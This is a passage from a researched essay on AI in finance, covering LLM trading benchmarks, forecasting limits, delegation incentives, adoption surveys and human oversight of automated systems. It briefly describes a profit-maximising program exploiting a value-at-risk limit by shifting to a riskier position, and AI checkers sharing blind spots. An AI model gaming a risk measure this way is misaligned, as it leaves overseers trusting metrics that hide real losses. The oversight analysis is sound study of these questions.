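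Some longer tests look more favourable. In *StockBench* (2025), most models beat a buy-and-hold strategy over a four-month period after their training data ended, but that strategy earned only 0.4 per cent, and several of the models earned a little over 2 per cent. *When Agents Trade* (2025) concludes that agents "can indeed trade profitably in real time", but one of its agents lost 38.72 per cent on Tesla shares when it ran on an OpenAI model and gained 21.91 per cent when it ran on a Google one. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), the models that scored highest on LMArena, a popular ranking of general ability, did not necessarily trade best.

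To tell skill from luck, a researcher needs many runs and a way to remove what the market itself contributed. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested six models in 91 runs over three periods of the US market (a crash, a slow decline and a rise). For each run, Wang fitted the equation

$$r_t - f_t = \alpha + \beta_1 M_t + \beta_2 S_t + \beta_3 G_t + \beta_4 W_t + \varepsilon_t$$

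where $r_t$ is the agent's return on day $t$ and $f_t$ is the return on safe government debt. The next four terms give the return the agent would have made merely by holding the market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners in its usual proportions. Alpha, the constant left over, is the part that might be skill. No run had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, the four exposures accounted for 78 per cent of the return.

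Wang also compared each decision with the same decision applied to a random share from the same sector on the same day. The agents' choices ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected from chance. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart, while the best and worst models in the 2026 period were 8.7 points apart. A live contest usually provides only one run per model, which is very weak evidence of how good the model is.

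The study also shows how easily a test on past data can make an agent look skilled when it isn't. One way is to choose the shares with hindsight. Wang's list has 56 companies that are large today, and an equal holding in each would have earned 40.1 per cent in 2020, against 17.2 per cent for a fund tracking the S&P 500. Even an agent picking at random from that list would have looked very skilled. Another way is to match news to prices by date alone, which lets the agent trade at the closing price on headlines that came out after the close. When Wang did this, a simple rule for trading on earnings news made 0.32 per cent per trade in 2026. The same rule lost money when the headlines had the correct times.

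A language model may also have memorized the outcomes it is asked to predict. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna which way a company's share would move on its earnings announcement, giving it only the ticker symbol and the relevant dates. It was right 59.2 per cent of the time for announcements before its training data ended and 53.3 per cent for later ones. An agent built on a Google model made an average of 0.33 per cent per announcement on the earlier dates when it was given the company's name, and lost 0.26 per cent on the later ones.

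Agents trading outside the laboratory have not done better. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe two groups of agents that their own company ran. In one, 3,505 agents traded users' real money in volatile "memecoin" markets for three weeks, and 16.2 per cent of the accounts made a profit. This was a harsh test, because the contest charged 2.3 per cent on each trade and periodically eliminated the weakest coin. In the other group, most agents traded with pretend money at live prices. They made a profit on 41 per cent of their completed trades, compared with 50 per cent for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange, though that sample came from a leaderboard, which may favour successful people. But the typical agent also borrowed just as heavily in the most volatile markets as in the calmest, which is a mistake whichever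 traders it is compared with.

Wang's models were small or mid-sized, so stronger ones might still succeed. But when Barton and colleagues replayed 416 real situations to several leading models, they found no statistically reliable difference in the quality of their decisions, though they tested only short-term trading. The best-known success among specialised programs is Medallion, a fund that trades using Renaissance Technologies' computer models. In a 2019 book about the firm, Gregory Zuckerman put the fund's average return from 1988 to 2018 at about 66 per cent a year before fees. People write books about Medallion because it succeeded, while unsuccessful funds close and often vanish from the databases, so the published records of surviving machine-run funds look better than the record of the whole group. Renaissance also limits the fund's size, which makes sense if a trading advantage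 shrinks as more money is used to exploit it.

However, a program might not need to beat the market to take over a fund manager's job. Most human managers fail to beat the market after fees, so a program that matched them at lower cost would be good enough. The agents in Wang's study also followed instructions well. When a prompt asked for 30 per cent cash in uncertain markets, the share of the portfolio in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by an average of 30.3 percentage points. A person with an investment policy could therefore have a program carry it out, even if the program is bad at choosing stocks.

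### Forecasting the economy

The evidence is weaker still for forecasts of whole economies. Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici, of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, used Google's PaLM language model to forecast US inflation between 2019 and 2023. Its errors were smaller in most years than those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running poll of economists. But PaLM's training data overlapped with those years. A model that can reproduce individual share movements in 2022 from its training data could easily do the same with the inflation rate.

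A fair test requires recording forecasts in advance and waiting years for enough results. Fernández-Villaverde adds that old data become less useful as new data arrive, because the economy keeps changing. Economists who study the effect of interest rates on output often discard data from before the early 1980s. He therefore expects that by 2050 we will not know radically more about how the US economy as a whole behaves. Records of individual households are also of limited help, because people who were single in their forties in the 1990s differ in many ways from people who are single at that age now.

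The commercial incentive to improve economic models is also indirect. A bank or fund can profit from a better inflation forecast by trading on it, but the Federal Reserve doesn't earn more by setting interest rates well. P1 therefore has much less support for economic models than for credit scores.

### Crises that no past data describe

Some economists think that no amount of spending will make models good enough for certain decisions. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), Danielsson and Uthemann observe that a typical rich country suffers a systemic financial crisis in only one year out of 43. The few crises on record are also a poor guide to the next one. All involve heavy borrowing, a rush for safe assets and mutual mistrust, but the details differ each time, and authorities who had foreseen them would have acted to prevent the crisis.

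A more fundamental problem is that the crucial information may not exist before a crisis. A bank normally tries to maximise its profit, but on perhaps one day in a thousand it puts survival first. How it will behave on that day depends on what it expects other banks to do, and its managers probably don't know themselves. A program can't learn this from the 999 ordinary days, so Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that it is most likely to be wrong when its decisions matter most.

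People are also bad at predicting crises. In 2008, bankers and regulators with decades of experience failed to see the danger in bundled sub-prime mortgages, a danger that Danielsson and Uthemann describe as practically impossible to discover beforehand. They show that crises are hard to predict, but not that people predict them better than programs do. Khoei's underwriters are some evidence that people adapt faster, but deciding to make smaller car loans in a pandemic is very different from deciding whether to rescue a bank.

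Programs might also supply some of the missing information. Danielsson and Uthemann propose that regulators connect their own AI system to those of private firms and ask how each would respond to a hypothetical shock. The regulator could then feed the combined answers back to the firms' systems and ask again, which nobody could do quickly with several hundred human treasurers. But Danielsson and Uthemann accept that firms would find ways to game the regulator's system.

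### When the decision changes the pattern

The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, who published it in 1976, applies even when data are plentiful. Suppose that unemployment, $U$, follows

$$U = 5 - 0.5(\pi - \pi^e)$$

where $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation that people expected when they agreed wages and prices. For many years people have expected 2 per cent. In the years when inflation happened to reach 4 per cent, unemployment fell to 4. A program trained on this record would advise the central bank to keep inflation at 4 per cent permanently. Once it did so, people would come to expect 4 per cent, the term in brackets would be zero, and unemployment would go back to 5. The record was accurate, but the pattern in it depended on a policy that the program's advice brought to an end.

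Firms face the same problem on a smaller scale. Fernández-Villaverde gives the example of an airline that uses its sales records to work out how customers respond to the price of a business-class seat. If the airline changes its rules for free upgrades, some customers will buy a cheaper ticket and hope for an upgrade, and the airline can't tell from its old records how many will do this.

He acknowledges that an airline can respond by experimenting, although one that kept changing its upgrade rules would annoy its customers. Amazon can test a new home page layout at almost no cost, but a central bank can't raise interest rates just to see what happens. A single shop is also too small for its experiments to affect national prices, whereas a government's policy changes everyone's behaviour at once. The critique is therefore a serious objection to automated monetary policy but a fairly weak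 one to automated lending.

Lucas's objection also applies to models built by people, since he was criticising those that economists had built and central banks were using. The usual remedy is a model that represents people's aims and expectations explicitly and can be used to predict how they would respond to a new rule. Fernández-Villaverde says that machine learning by itself has little to contribute to such models, except in helping to estimate them. A program could use such a model, but someone would still have to get the theory of human behaviour right.

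### When the target stops measuring what it should

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is roughly that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. A common example is value at risk (VaR), which many banks use to set limits on their traders. A 99 per cent daily VaR is the loss that a position should exceed on no more than 1 per cent of days.

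Suppose a bank limits a trader's VaR to 1 million dollars, and the trader holds a position that loses 2 million on 2 per cent of days and makes a small profit on the rest. Its VaR is 2 million, so it breaks the limit. The trader replaces it with one that loses 50 million on 0.9 per cent of days. Losses now occur on fewer than 1 per cent of days, so VaR excludes them. But averaged over all days, these losses have risen from 40,000 dollars to 450,000. A program trained to maximise profit within the limit could arrive at the second position without anyone intending to deceive the bank.

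A bank can choose a better measure, such as expected shortfall, which international bank rules now use for market risk. It averages the losses on the worst days instead of giving the loss at which those days begin. Over the worst 1 per cent of days, it would be 2 million dollars for the first position and 45 million for the second. But the bank then needs a reliable estimate of rare losses, and traders have a reason to find positions for which that estimate is too low.

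People exploit targets as well. Danielsson and Uthemann mention banks that reported some of the highest levels of capital before 2008 and failed anyway. The trader in the example could be either a person or a program, so Goodhart's law doesn't show that people should keep the decision. But it does mean that a model's measured performance may keep improving after its real performance has stopped improving, and a program that searches more positions will probably find the gaps in a measure sooner.

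### What more computing cannot supply

In 2016 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, predicted that data and AI would eventually make a planned economy possible. Fernández-Villaverde's reply develops Hayek's point about scattered knowledge, using his own university department's timetable as an example. A planner who knows the preferences of about 32 professors can find the best way to assign their courses in a couple of hours with a spreadsheet. But a professor who wouldn't much mind teaching a large new course has no reason to say so, because he will get extra work and no extra pay. If the department offers to pay, he has a reason to exaggerate how much he dislikes the idea. A faster computer doesn't help with either problem, and it can't make him think of a new course.

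A program can infer what people want from what they do, without asking them, and Amazon learns a lot about its customers this way. But much of what Amazon learns comes from choices that people make with their own money in a market, and a planner would replace those choices. People can also fake their behaviour if they know it will determine their workload, and Fernández-Villaverde expects that his colleagues would.

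However, the example may prove too much, because Fernández-Villaverde's objections apply to any planner, human or not. Human planners face the same professors and the same evasions, yet universities produce timetables every year. Large firms also assign work and money internally without a market, often badly, and would have a reason to use a program that did it even slightly better.

### The decisions that the evidence covers

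In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), Danielsson and Uthemann divide regulators' work in a way that also fits private finance. They think AI is well suited to day-to-day supervision, such as looking for fraud or checking how a firm manages its risks, because data is plentiful, the rules seldom change, and mistakes do little harm. There is much less data on preventing and containing crises, and the objectives may become clear only when a crisis arrives.

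Consumer lending and stopping suspicious card payments resemble day-to-day supervision. Nearly all the good evidence for P1 comes from decisions of this sort, which firms make in very large numbers and can check against the results. Choosing shares also produces plenty of data, but rivals compete away any advantage a model finds, and the language-model agents tested so far have shown no reliable skill at it. Setting interest rates and rescuing banks are much more like crisis prevention. A central bank has only one economy, so it can't test a program the way a lender can, by sending it half the applications and comparing the results.

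## Whether better models lead firms to hand decisions over

A lender may know that its program makes better loans than its staff do and still let the staff decide. P2 predicts that fewer firms will do this as models improve. Aghion and Tirole's model gives part of the reason, which is that the better a subordinate is, the less a superior gains from checking him. But their model has only one firm, so it leaves out competition, which can push a firm to delegate even when its managers would rather not.

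### Two lenders

Suppose two lenders compete for the same borrowers. Both have a program that assesses applications, and each must choose between keeping staff to review the program's decisions and letting the program decide alone. Their yearly profits, in millions of dollars, might be:

| | B keeps review | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
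| A delegates | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

If one lender lets a model make its loan decisions while a rival still has people review them, the first lender can answer applicants in minutes and charge them less because it pays no reviewers, so it takes much of the rival's business. If both lenders use models this way, neither takes customers from the other, competition forces them to pass the savings on to borrowers, and both lose money on mistakes that a reviewer would have caught.

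Lender A earns more by delegating, whatever B does. If B keeps its reviewers, A earns 14 by delegating and 10 by reviewing. If B delegates, A earns 7 by delegating and 4 by reviewing. B faces the same choice, so both delegate and earn 7 each, though each would earn 10 if both kept their reviewers. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If only one lender rehired its reviewers, its earnings would fall from 7 to 4, so neither has a reason to do so alone.

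The table leaves out the borrowers, who may benefit from quicker and cheaper loans. Ordinary price competition has the same structure, and governments encourage it because customers benefit. So the game shows how firms might delegate more than they would like, but not that anyone else has reason to object.

It also assumes that mistakes cost the lenders fairly little. Let $d$ be any further cost of delegating, such as fines, or bad loans beyond those the table already counts. Delegating is the better choice against a reviewing rival if $14-d>10$, and against a delegating rival if $7-d>4$. Both lenders therefore delegate if $d$ is below 3, and both keep their reviewers if it is above 4. Between 3 and 4, each does best by doing the opposite of the other, so an automated lender and a lender with human reviewers can share the market. Liability for the program's errors raises $d$, and a better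 model lowers it by making fewer costly mistakes. If the game is roughly right, models could improve for years without changing what firms do, and then change it quickly once $d$ falls below 4.

Borrowers must also care little whether a person reviews their applications. If enough borrowers would pay extra for a human decision, a lender that keeps its reviewers might earn 8 when its rival delegates, and it would then earn less by copying the rival.

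The lenders in the table choose only once, whereas real lenders meet year after year. Each could keep its reviewers on the understanding that it will dismiss them if the other does. Suppose a lender values a dollar of next year's profit at $\delta$ dollars today. Breaking the understanding earns it 14 for one year and 7 in every later year, so it does better to go on reviewing if

$$\frac{10}{1-\delta} \ge 14 + \frac{7\delta}{1-\delta}$$

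This holds when $\delta$ is at least 4/7, or about 0.57, and most firms value next year's profit more highly than that. With $\delta$ at 0.9, a lender would keep its reviewers even if its rival would take five years to notice they were gone. With dozens of lenders the understanding is much more fragile, because nobody can punish one defector without hurting all the others, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a firm's reviewers read the files. An explicit agreement might also break competition law. The pressure to delegate should therefore be strongest in crowded markets where firms can't see one another's procedures. Trading fits that description better than mortgage lending in a country with five big banks.

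Firms do seem to feel some pressure of this kind. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) describes banks hurrying to introduce AI agents. But a bank can do that and still keep everyone who checks them, and competition sometimes gives firms a reason to use people. The Chinese small-business lender in Chen and colleagues' study brought its loan officers back partly to reach a wider range of customers.

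### Delegation that invites more delegation

In the game, the payoffs don't depend on how long the lenders have been delegating. But Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that delegation makes further delegation more attractive. The paper, prepared for the August 2026 symposium at Jackson Hole, an annual meeting of central bankers and economists, describes two feedback loops.

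Brunnermeier describes a Learning Loop, in which firms that delegate more also use AI systems more, and the companies that make the systems learn from this use. The systems improve, which gives firms a reason to delegate more. He borrows a point from Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, that buyers of information used to have to pay for it before knowing what it was. Someone who consults a language model now gives the AI company proprietary knowledge in the prompt before receiving an answer.

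The loop depends on a few companies getting much of the use, as they do in finance. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76 per cent of financial firms used OpenAI's models and 57 per cent used Google's. Those companies must also be free to learn from what their customers type. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists data use and confidentiality among the terms British firms now focus on when negotiating AI contracts. A bank that forbids its supplier to train on its prompts is largely outside the loop, though the supplier may still learn from which products sell.

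The Complexity Loop starts in the market. When many AI agents that people can't interpret deal with one another, it becomes harder to predict how the market as a whole will respond. People can't keep up, so they pass more decisions to agents, which makes the market even more complicated.

But people who can't follow a market don't have to use a program to trade in it. Brunnermeier suggests that less sophisticated traders might withdraw, or move to venues that exclude AI traders. People can also learn from the machines. He notes that Go players became better and more original after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but he expects the harm to people's understanding to outweigh this learning at first.

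A loop can also weaken with each round. If delegating another 10 decisions in every hundred leads firms to delegate 5 more, and those 5 lead to 2.5 more, the total increase levels off at 20. If 10 lead to 12 more, the process continues until nothing is left to delegate. Brunnermeier doesn't estimate the strength of either loop. He calls his policy proposals speculative and says that AI's advantages for finance probably outweigh the risks, so the paper is better evidence that runaway delegation is possible than that it is happening.

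### Cheap work and scarce checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives a more formal account of why firms might stop checking. In its model, the cost to automate a task, $c_A$, falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost to verify the result, $c_H$, falls much more slowly, because it depends on people's time and on how long the results take to arrive. As the gap between the two costs widens, there is more work that programs can do but people can't afford to check.

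Catalini and colleagues sort tasks by these two costs. Blocking suspicious card payments would belong in their "Safe Industrial Zone", since a program does it cheaply and cardholders soon report payments blocked by mistake. A program can also write a thirty-year investment plan for a pension fund at almost no cost, but nobody will know for decades whether the plan was good. Such tasks make up the "Runaway Risk Zone". The remaining tasks are still hard to automate, whether or not people can check them.

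Suppose an analyst charges 100 dollars for a credit report, a program can write one for a dollar, and an expert charges 60 to check the program's report. A bank that uses the program and pays for the check saves 39 dollars per report. If the program's cost then falls to one cent, the bank saves only slightly more, 39.99 dollars, but it would save 99.99 if it skipped the check. This puts pressure on the bank to cut back on checking, because nearly all the money it could still save is there.

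Whether the bank skips the check depends on who bears the losses. If 2 per cent of unchecked reports contain a mistake that costs 5,000 dollars, skipping the check causes an average loss of 100 dollars per report, so a 60-dollar check is worth paying for. But if the bank bears only 1,000 dollars of each loss, its average loss is 20 dollars per report, and it saves money by skipping the check. Catalini and colleagues call the damage that firms cause in this way a "Trojan Horse" externality. They expect it to accumulate unnoticed because the programs' output meets every measured target.

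Catalini and colleagues also think that the supply of competent checkers will shrink. People learn to judge work by first doing it, so a bank that automates its junior analysts' tasks is no longer training its future reviewers. Meanwhile, senior staff turn their experience into training data for the systems that will replace them. As evidence, Catalini's team cites Erik Brynjolfsson's US research, which found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, warns that an earlier version of this finding was not specific to finance. He also cites a field study of customer support in which an AI assistant helped novices much more than experienced workers.

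A firm that runs short of people to check an AI system's work may use a second AI system to check it. If each of two independent checks misses 5 per cent of errors, together they miss only 0.25 per cent. But if both systems have the same blind spots, they may miss the same 5 per cent, and the second check makes the firm more confident without catching more errors. Catalini and colleagues expect shared blind spots because the systems have much the same training.

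They describe three measures that could prevent this outcome. Better monitoring tools could compress an agent's behaviour into a few signals that an expert can read quickly, which would lower $c_H$. Simulated practice could train new experts once the junior jobs are gone. Developers could also design systems that fall back on a safe default when nobody is supervising them closely. The first two would let people check more, while a safe default would limit the harm when they don't check.

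The model probably overstates how much human time checking takes, at least in finance. The car lender in Jansen and colleagues' experiment could check its program's decisions by comparing default rates rather than rereading them, and that comparison takes about as much work for a million loans as for a thousand. When firms make large numbers of decisions, the effort of checking each one can fall nearly as fast as the effort of making it, provided the results arrive soon enough. Human time limits checking much more tightly when decisions are rare or their results take decades.

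Catalini and colleagues also explain that people first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code because they could check the output in seconds. This implies that firms hold back where checking takes much more effort, yet they also predict that competition will drive firms to deploy AI where checking its output is impractical. Both could be true if firms are cautious at first and reckless later. Software development may be where financial firms are first becoming less cautious. The Cambridge Centre reports that 42 per cent of financial firms have fully deployed AI in software engineering, and that programs now write code so fast that manual review is becoming less effective.

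### What the surveys count

Firms can delegate decisions to different degrees. A program may only advise a person who decides and acts, prepare an action for a person to approve, or act alone within limits that somebody set beforehand. Most published figures combine these three cases.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, called for new controls on AI in June 2026. According to CNA, it cited the Cambridge survey's finding that 52 per cent of financial firms were actively adopting agentic AI. This figure combines the 23 per cent that were "scaling" or "transforming" with the 29 per cent that were running pilots. Fintech News reports that the survey ran between October 2025 and January 2026 and covered 203 fintech companies and 149 traditional institutions, along with AI vendors and regulators.

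The 52 per cent figure includes any firm that uses agents, whether the agents sort invoices or move client money, and a two-person fintech counts as much as a large bank. The most common uses of AI in the survey were internal, such as automating routine processes (79 per cent of firms, including pilots). More than half of the firms surveyed spent under 100,000 dollars a year on AI, yet they reported high maturity in agentic AI.

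Fifty-seven per cent of fintechs were adopting agents, compared with 45 per cent of traditional institutions. Both groups can rent the same models from the same companies, so model quality can't explain the difference. Old computer systems and poor data explain it better. Forty-nine per cent of traditional institutions said that data problems held them back, compared with 34 per cent of fintechs. P2 leaves out the important point that a model can improve a great deal without becoming any easier for a particular bank to use.

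The newest official figures come from the fourth UK survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct. They published it in October 2026 as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of 196 firms, 86 per cent used AI. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that answered the full survey, and they describe those firms, not the whole sector. Of those 105, 80 per cent had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out.

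Only 2 per cent of respondents had given agents broad autonomy, according to Lewis Silkin, or about two firms if this is also a share of the 105. Fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments.

The 2024 survey also produced a figure of 2 per cent, but it is not directly comparable, because it was a share of AI uses and the 2026 figure is a share of firms. A firm with one autonomous agent and five hundred supervised ones would add about one percentage point to the 2026 figure and almost nothing to the 2024 one. In 2024, 55 per cent of uses involved some automated decision-making. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* adds that 24 per cent of these were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system made a range of decisions itself and left critical or ambiguous ones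 to people.

Counting firms also doesn't reflect their size. Ten respondents accounted for 43 per cent of the AI systems in the 2026 survey and 62 per cent of those that the firms considered highly material. If the largest bank in the country let its agents lend on their own, the share of autonomous firms would hardly change.

In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, 62 per cent of financial firms had deployed agents and 93 per cent of those gave the agents autonomy, Banking Dive reports. That makes about 58 per cent of all the firms, compared with 2 per cent in the British survey. The most likely explanation is that "autonomy" meant different things in the two surveys. An agent that answers routine emails without asking anyone is autonomous in one sense, but few banks would say it had broad autonomy.

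### From trading to interest rates

Programs act alone most often in trading. According to Davey, they handled over half of US share volume by early 2017, and Brunnermeier says algorithmic market makers supply most of the liquidity. A market maker is a firm that continually offers both to buy and to sell, so that others can trade immediately. Its program changes those offers without human approval.

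Algorithmic trading volume, however, exaggerates how much judgement people have handed over. When a broker's program carries out a pension fund's sale of a million shares, the whole million counts as algorithmic, although a person decided to sell. Newer kinds of AI play a smaller part in trading. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that British firms still make limited use of AI for autonomous trading and execution. Algorithms can still be common in the market, since many follow rules that people wrote, and a firm may not think of them as AI.

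In consumer credit, too, older programs act alone while newer ones mostly advise. The American car lender let its program decide about half of 2 million applications, and the Chinese lender ran for more than two years with no loan officers, and neither needed an AI agent to do so. In the Cambridge survey, 54 per cent of financial firms use or are piloting AI in credit risk modelling. That figure doesn't distinguish lenders whose staff decide after reading the model's estimate from lenders with no such staff, so it can't show how many loans programs approve.

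Software's role in mortgage lending is closer to advice, at least formally. In the United States, many applications go through an automated underwriting system owned by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The system returns a recommendation, and the lender checks the borrower's documents and makes the loan. But a lender that plans to sell the mortgage to one of these companies has little reason to go against the recommendation of that company's system, so the recommendation carries considerable authority.

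Large investors measure their risks on shared software platforms such as BlackRock's Aladdin. These platforms estimate how a fall in share prices or a rise in interest rates would affect a portfolio, and a manager then decides whether to sell. The software can also block orders that would break the investor's own limits, but otherwise it only advises. Still, thousands of managers who read similar estimates may well make similar decisions.

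Some shareholder voting is already automated. A fund that owns shares in thousands of companies has far more votes to cast than its staff can study. Many funds buy recommendations from a proxy adviser, a firm that analyses the proposals at company meetings, and some let the adviser's system fill in and submit their votes under a standing policy unless someone intervenes. The system applies that policy much as an index fund's program applies an index, so the people who write the policy have most of the influence. An AI system that analysed each proposal individually would take over more of the judgement, even if a portfolio manager still had to confirm the vote.

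Payments include both the most routine delegation and some of the newest. Card companies' programs have long stopped suspicious payments without asking anyone, while agents that start payments are at a much earlier stage. The FCA says that agents can already manage payments and investments and transact with other agents, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), but that statement doesn't show how much money they move. Several companies have applied to test agent payments with the FCA. In later guidance, the FCA asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an agent at all, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

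Ordinary savers seem less hesitant about taking advice from AI. Among 18- to 40-year-olds who are fairly new to investing, 80 per cent have turned to AI for help with it, according to FCA figures in The Paypers. That figure presumably includes both people who once asked a chatbot what a bond is and people who buy whatever it recommends.

Central banks have delegated the least. In the Cambridge survey of 130 central banks and other financial authorities, 48 per cent were only exploring AI or not using it. Those using it applied it mainly to supervision. The most common supervisory use was detecting market misconduct, for which 31 per cent had deployed or were testing AI. Committees still set interest rates and use forecasting models such as FRB/US only for advice. An AI simulation of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee exists, but Brunnermeier mentions it as a tool that could help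 traders predict the committee's decisions.

The two-lender game helps explain the difference. A central bank has no competitor that will take its customers if it spends six weeks on a decision. It also has a reason to avoid complicated automatic rules. Brunnermeier expects rules written by a central bank's own AI to be too complex for the public to follow, and he recommends strict, simple ones. But competition can't be the whole explanation, since many of the authorities also said they lacked trained staff and suitable technology.

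### An early stage or a lasting limit

Sisodia's synthesis of research up to October 2026 divides financial work into five layers: retrieving information, transforming it (such as by summarising it), analysing it, recommending an action, and owning the decision. He finds that AI is strongest in the lower layers and that full delegation remains rare at the top. He relies heavily on the 2024 British survey for the claim about the top layer, but the 2026 survey also supports it.

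Sisodia also proposes that firms let a program act alone only when mistakes are small or reversible and somebody can check the results independently. He says this rule explains why firms can automate summaries and meeting notes earlier than credit approval or trading. Historically this is wrong, because trading programs and credit scorecards were making decisions long before any program could write a decent summary. His rule suggests why firms could automate those decisions early, since one small loan or trade can do little harm and a firm soon has thousands of results to check. Summaries also do little harm, but until recently programs wrote them too badly for firms to automate them.

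Delegation to AI agents is probably at an early stage. The share of British firms using AI rose from 58 per cent in 2022 to 75 per cent in 2024 and 86 per cent in 2026, although the sample and the questions changed. Late in 2025, The Star reported a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40 per cent of financial firms would be using agents by the end of 2026. By October, twice that share of the British respondents had them, though firms that complete a long survey about AI may be unusually keen on it. In the Cambridge survey, 81 per cent of financial firms expected agentic AI to be meaningfully established by 2030. The FCA's *Mills Review*, an inquiry into AI in consumer finance, says that firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, but adds that "we don't know how far this goes".

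One reason the limit may last is that firms may not want to hand these decisions over. If fewer than one in ten even plan to let agents approve customers, trade or pay, the obstacle is probably more than a delay in installing the software. In the Cambridge survey, 55 per cent of financial firms named the loss of human oversight as a risk of AI. The financial gains have also been modest so far, with 40 per cent saying that AI had raised their profits and 43 per cent reporting no change.

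However, firms' plans are weak evidence of what they will do beyond the next year or two. A bank that wouldn't let an agent approve a loan in 2026 may allow it after a rival has done so for three years without a scandal. In the two-lender game, firms keep their reviewers until $d$ falls far enough, so a survey taken just before then would find hardly any firms planning to dismiss them.

The older systems suggest that both answers are right, for different decisions. Lenders first used credit scores to help their staff, then came to use them to decide ordinary loans automatically. Nothing obvious prevents AI agents from following the same path with small payments, routine trades and simple loans, where firms have competitors and plenty of results to learn from. The Federal Reserve has used its FRB/US model for three decades, but its policymakers still decide interest rates. It has neither the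 competitors nor the volume of data that would push it to automate those decisions. P2 therefore has good support for frequent, measurable decisions in competitive markets and little support elsewhere.

Even for frequent decisions, these surveys could miss the change. The Financial Stability Board has suggested that firms require human approval for an agent's transactions above a certain size. A bank could set that limit at 1,000 pounds this year, 10,000 the next and 100,000 the year after, and truthfully report each year that people approve its agents' large payments.

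## Whether human oversight keeps control with people

A bank that keeps raising its approval limit can still say that people oversee its agents. Human oversight means people monitor, approve, correct or stop what an automated system does. It is the usual reply to P3. On this view, firms that hand over millions of decisions can still understand, correct and withdraw them.

The argument that oversight keeps people in control is most convincing when it doesn't require anyone to review each decision. People choose the program's objective, limit what it can lose, test it before use, watch its results and can shut it off. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) calls this arrangement "human sovereignty". People don't have to perform every task, as long as they remain responsible for goals, boundaries, exceptions and the final override. These safeguards also back one another up. A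 fault that gets through the tests may still trip a loss limit, and if the limit is too high, somebody may notice the losses and turn the program off.

### Two systems, layer by layer

Suppose a firm runs a market-making program in one company's shares, which trade at about 50 dollars. Managers program it to earn the difference between its buying and selling prices, with a penalty for holding many shares. They cap its holding at 20,000 shares and make it stop for the day once it has lost 50,000 dollars. A separate, much simpler program checks every order against these limits before it goes to the exchange. The firm first tests the trading program on past prices, then on live prices with pretend money, then with real money and a cap of a few hundred shares. Once the program is fully live, a trader watches its profits and holdings and can cancel all its orders with one button.

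The firm needs both limits. A faulty program could stay under the cap and still lose a cent a share on millions of small trades until the loss limit stopped it. But the loss limit can't guarantee the price at which the firm sells. If bad news takes 8 per cent off the share price before anyone can trade, a full holding loses 80,000 dollars, and only the cap keeps the loss from being larger. These limits work without anyone having to predict the program's next order.

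A lender might use a model to estimate each applicant's chance of defaulting within two years. Managers choose that target and the cut-off for approval, and they cap each loan at $30,000 and total new lending at $10 million a week. They test the model on past loans left out of its training data, then let it score live applications for a few months while staff still make the decisions. After that, staff handle only applicants near the cut-off and appeals from people the model refused. Every month, someone compares actual defaults with the model's predictions. The lender can switch the model off by sending all applications back to staff.

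Human oversight sometimes stops a firm from delegating work to a new model. The Financial Stability Board collected examples from firms for a consultation in June 2026. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business and expected it to outperform the simpler model already in use. In tests, the new model did not consistently do so, and its training data differed from the data it would process in practice. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

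### Speed

A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a simple signal, and far longer to judge whether an order is sensible. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used message records from the London Stock Exchange to study races between firms to trade at an outdated price. Each share in the FTSE 100 index had about one race a minute. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and human reaction time is at least 20,000 times as long as that.

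The trader with the button therefore has no say over any single order. The limits still work, because the checking program applies them as fast as the trading program sends orders. By setting the limits, people have in effect decided in advance how much total exposure the firm can have. This gives them real control, but only if somebody has installed the limits properly, as Knight Capital's losses in 2012 showed.

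Credit has the opposite problem, since its results come too slowly. If most defaults take 18 months to appear and the lender makes 1,000 loans a week, it will have made about 78,000 loans before it knows how the first ones turned out. The weekly cap slows the damage from a bad model but doesn't help the lender detect it. Missed early payments give some warning, but a model that misjudges how borrowers behave in a recession will look fine until there is one, as may have happened with the automated car loans that Khoei studied.

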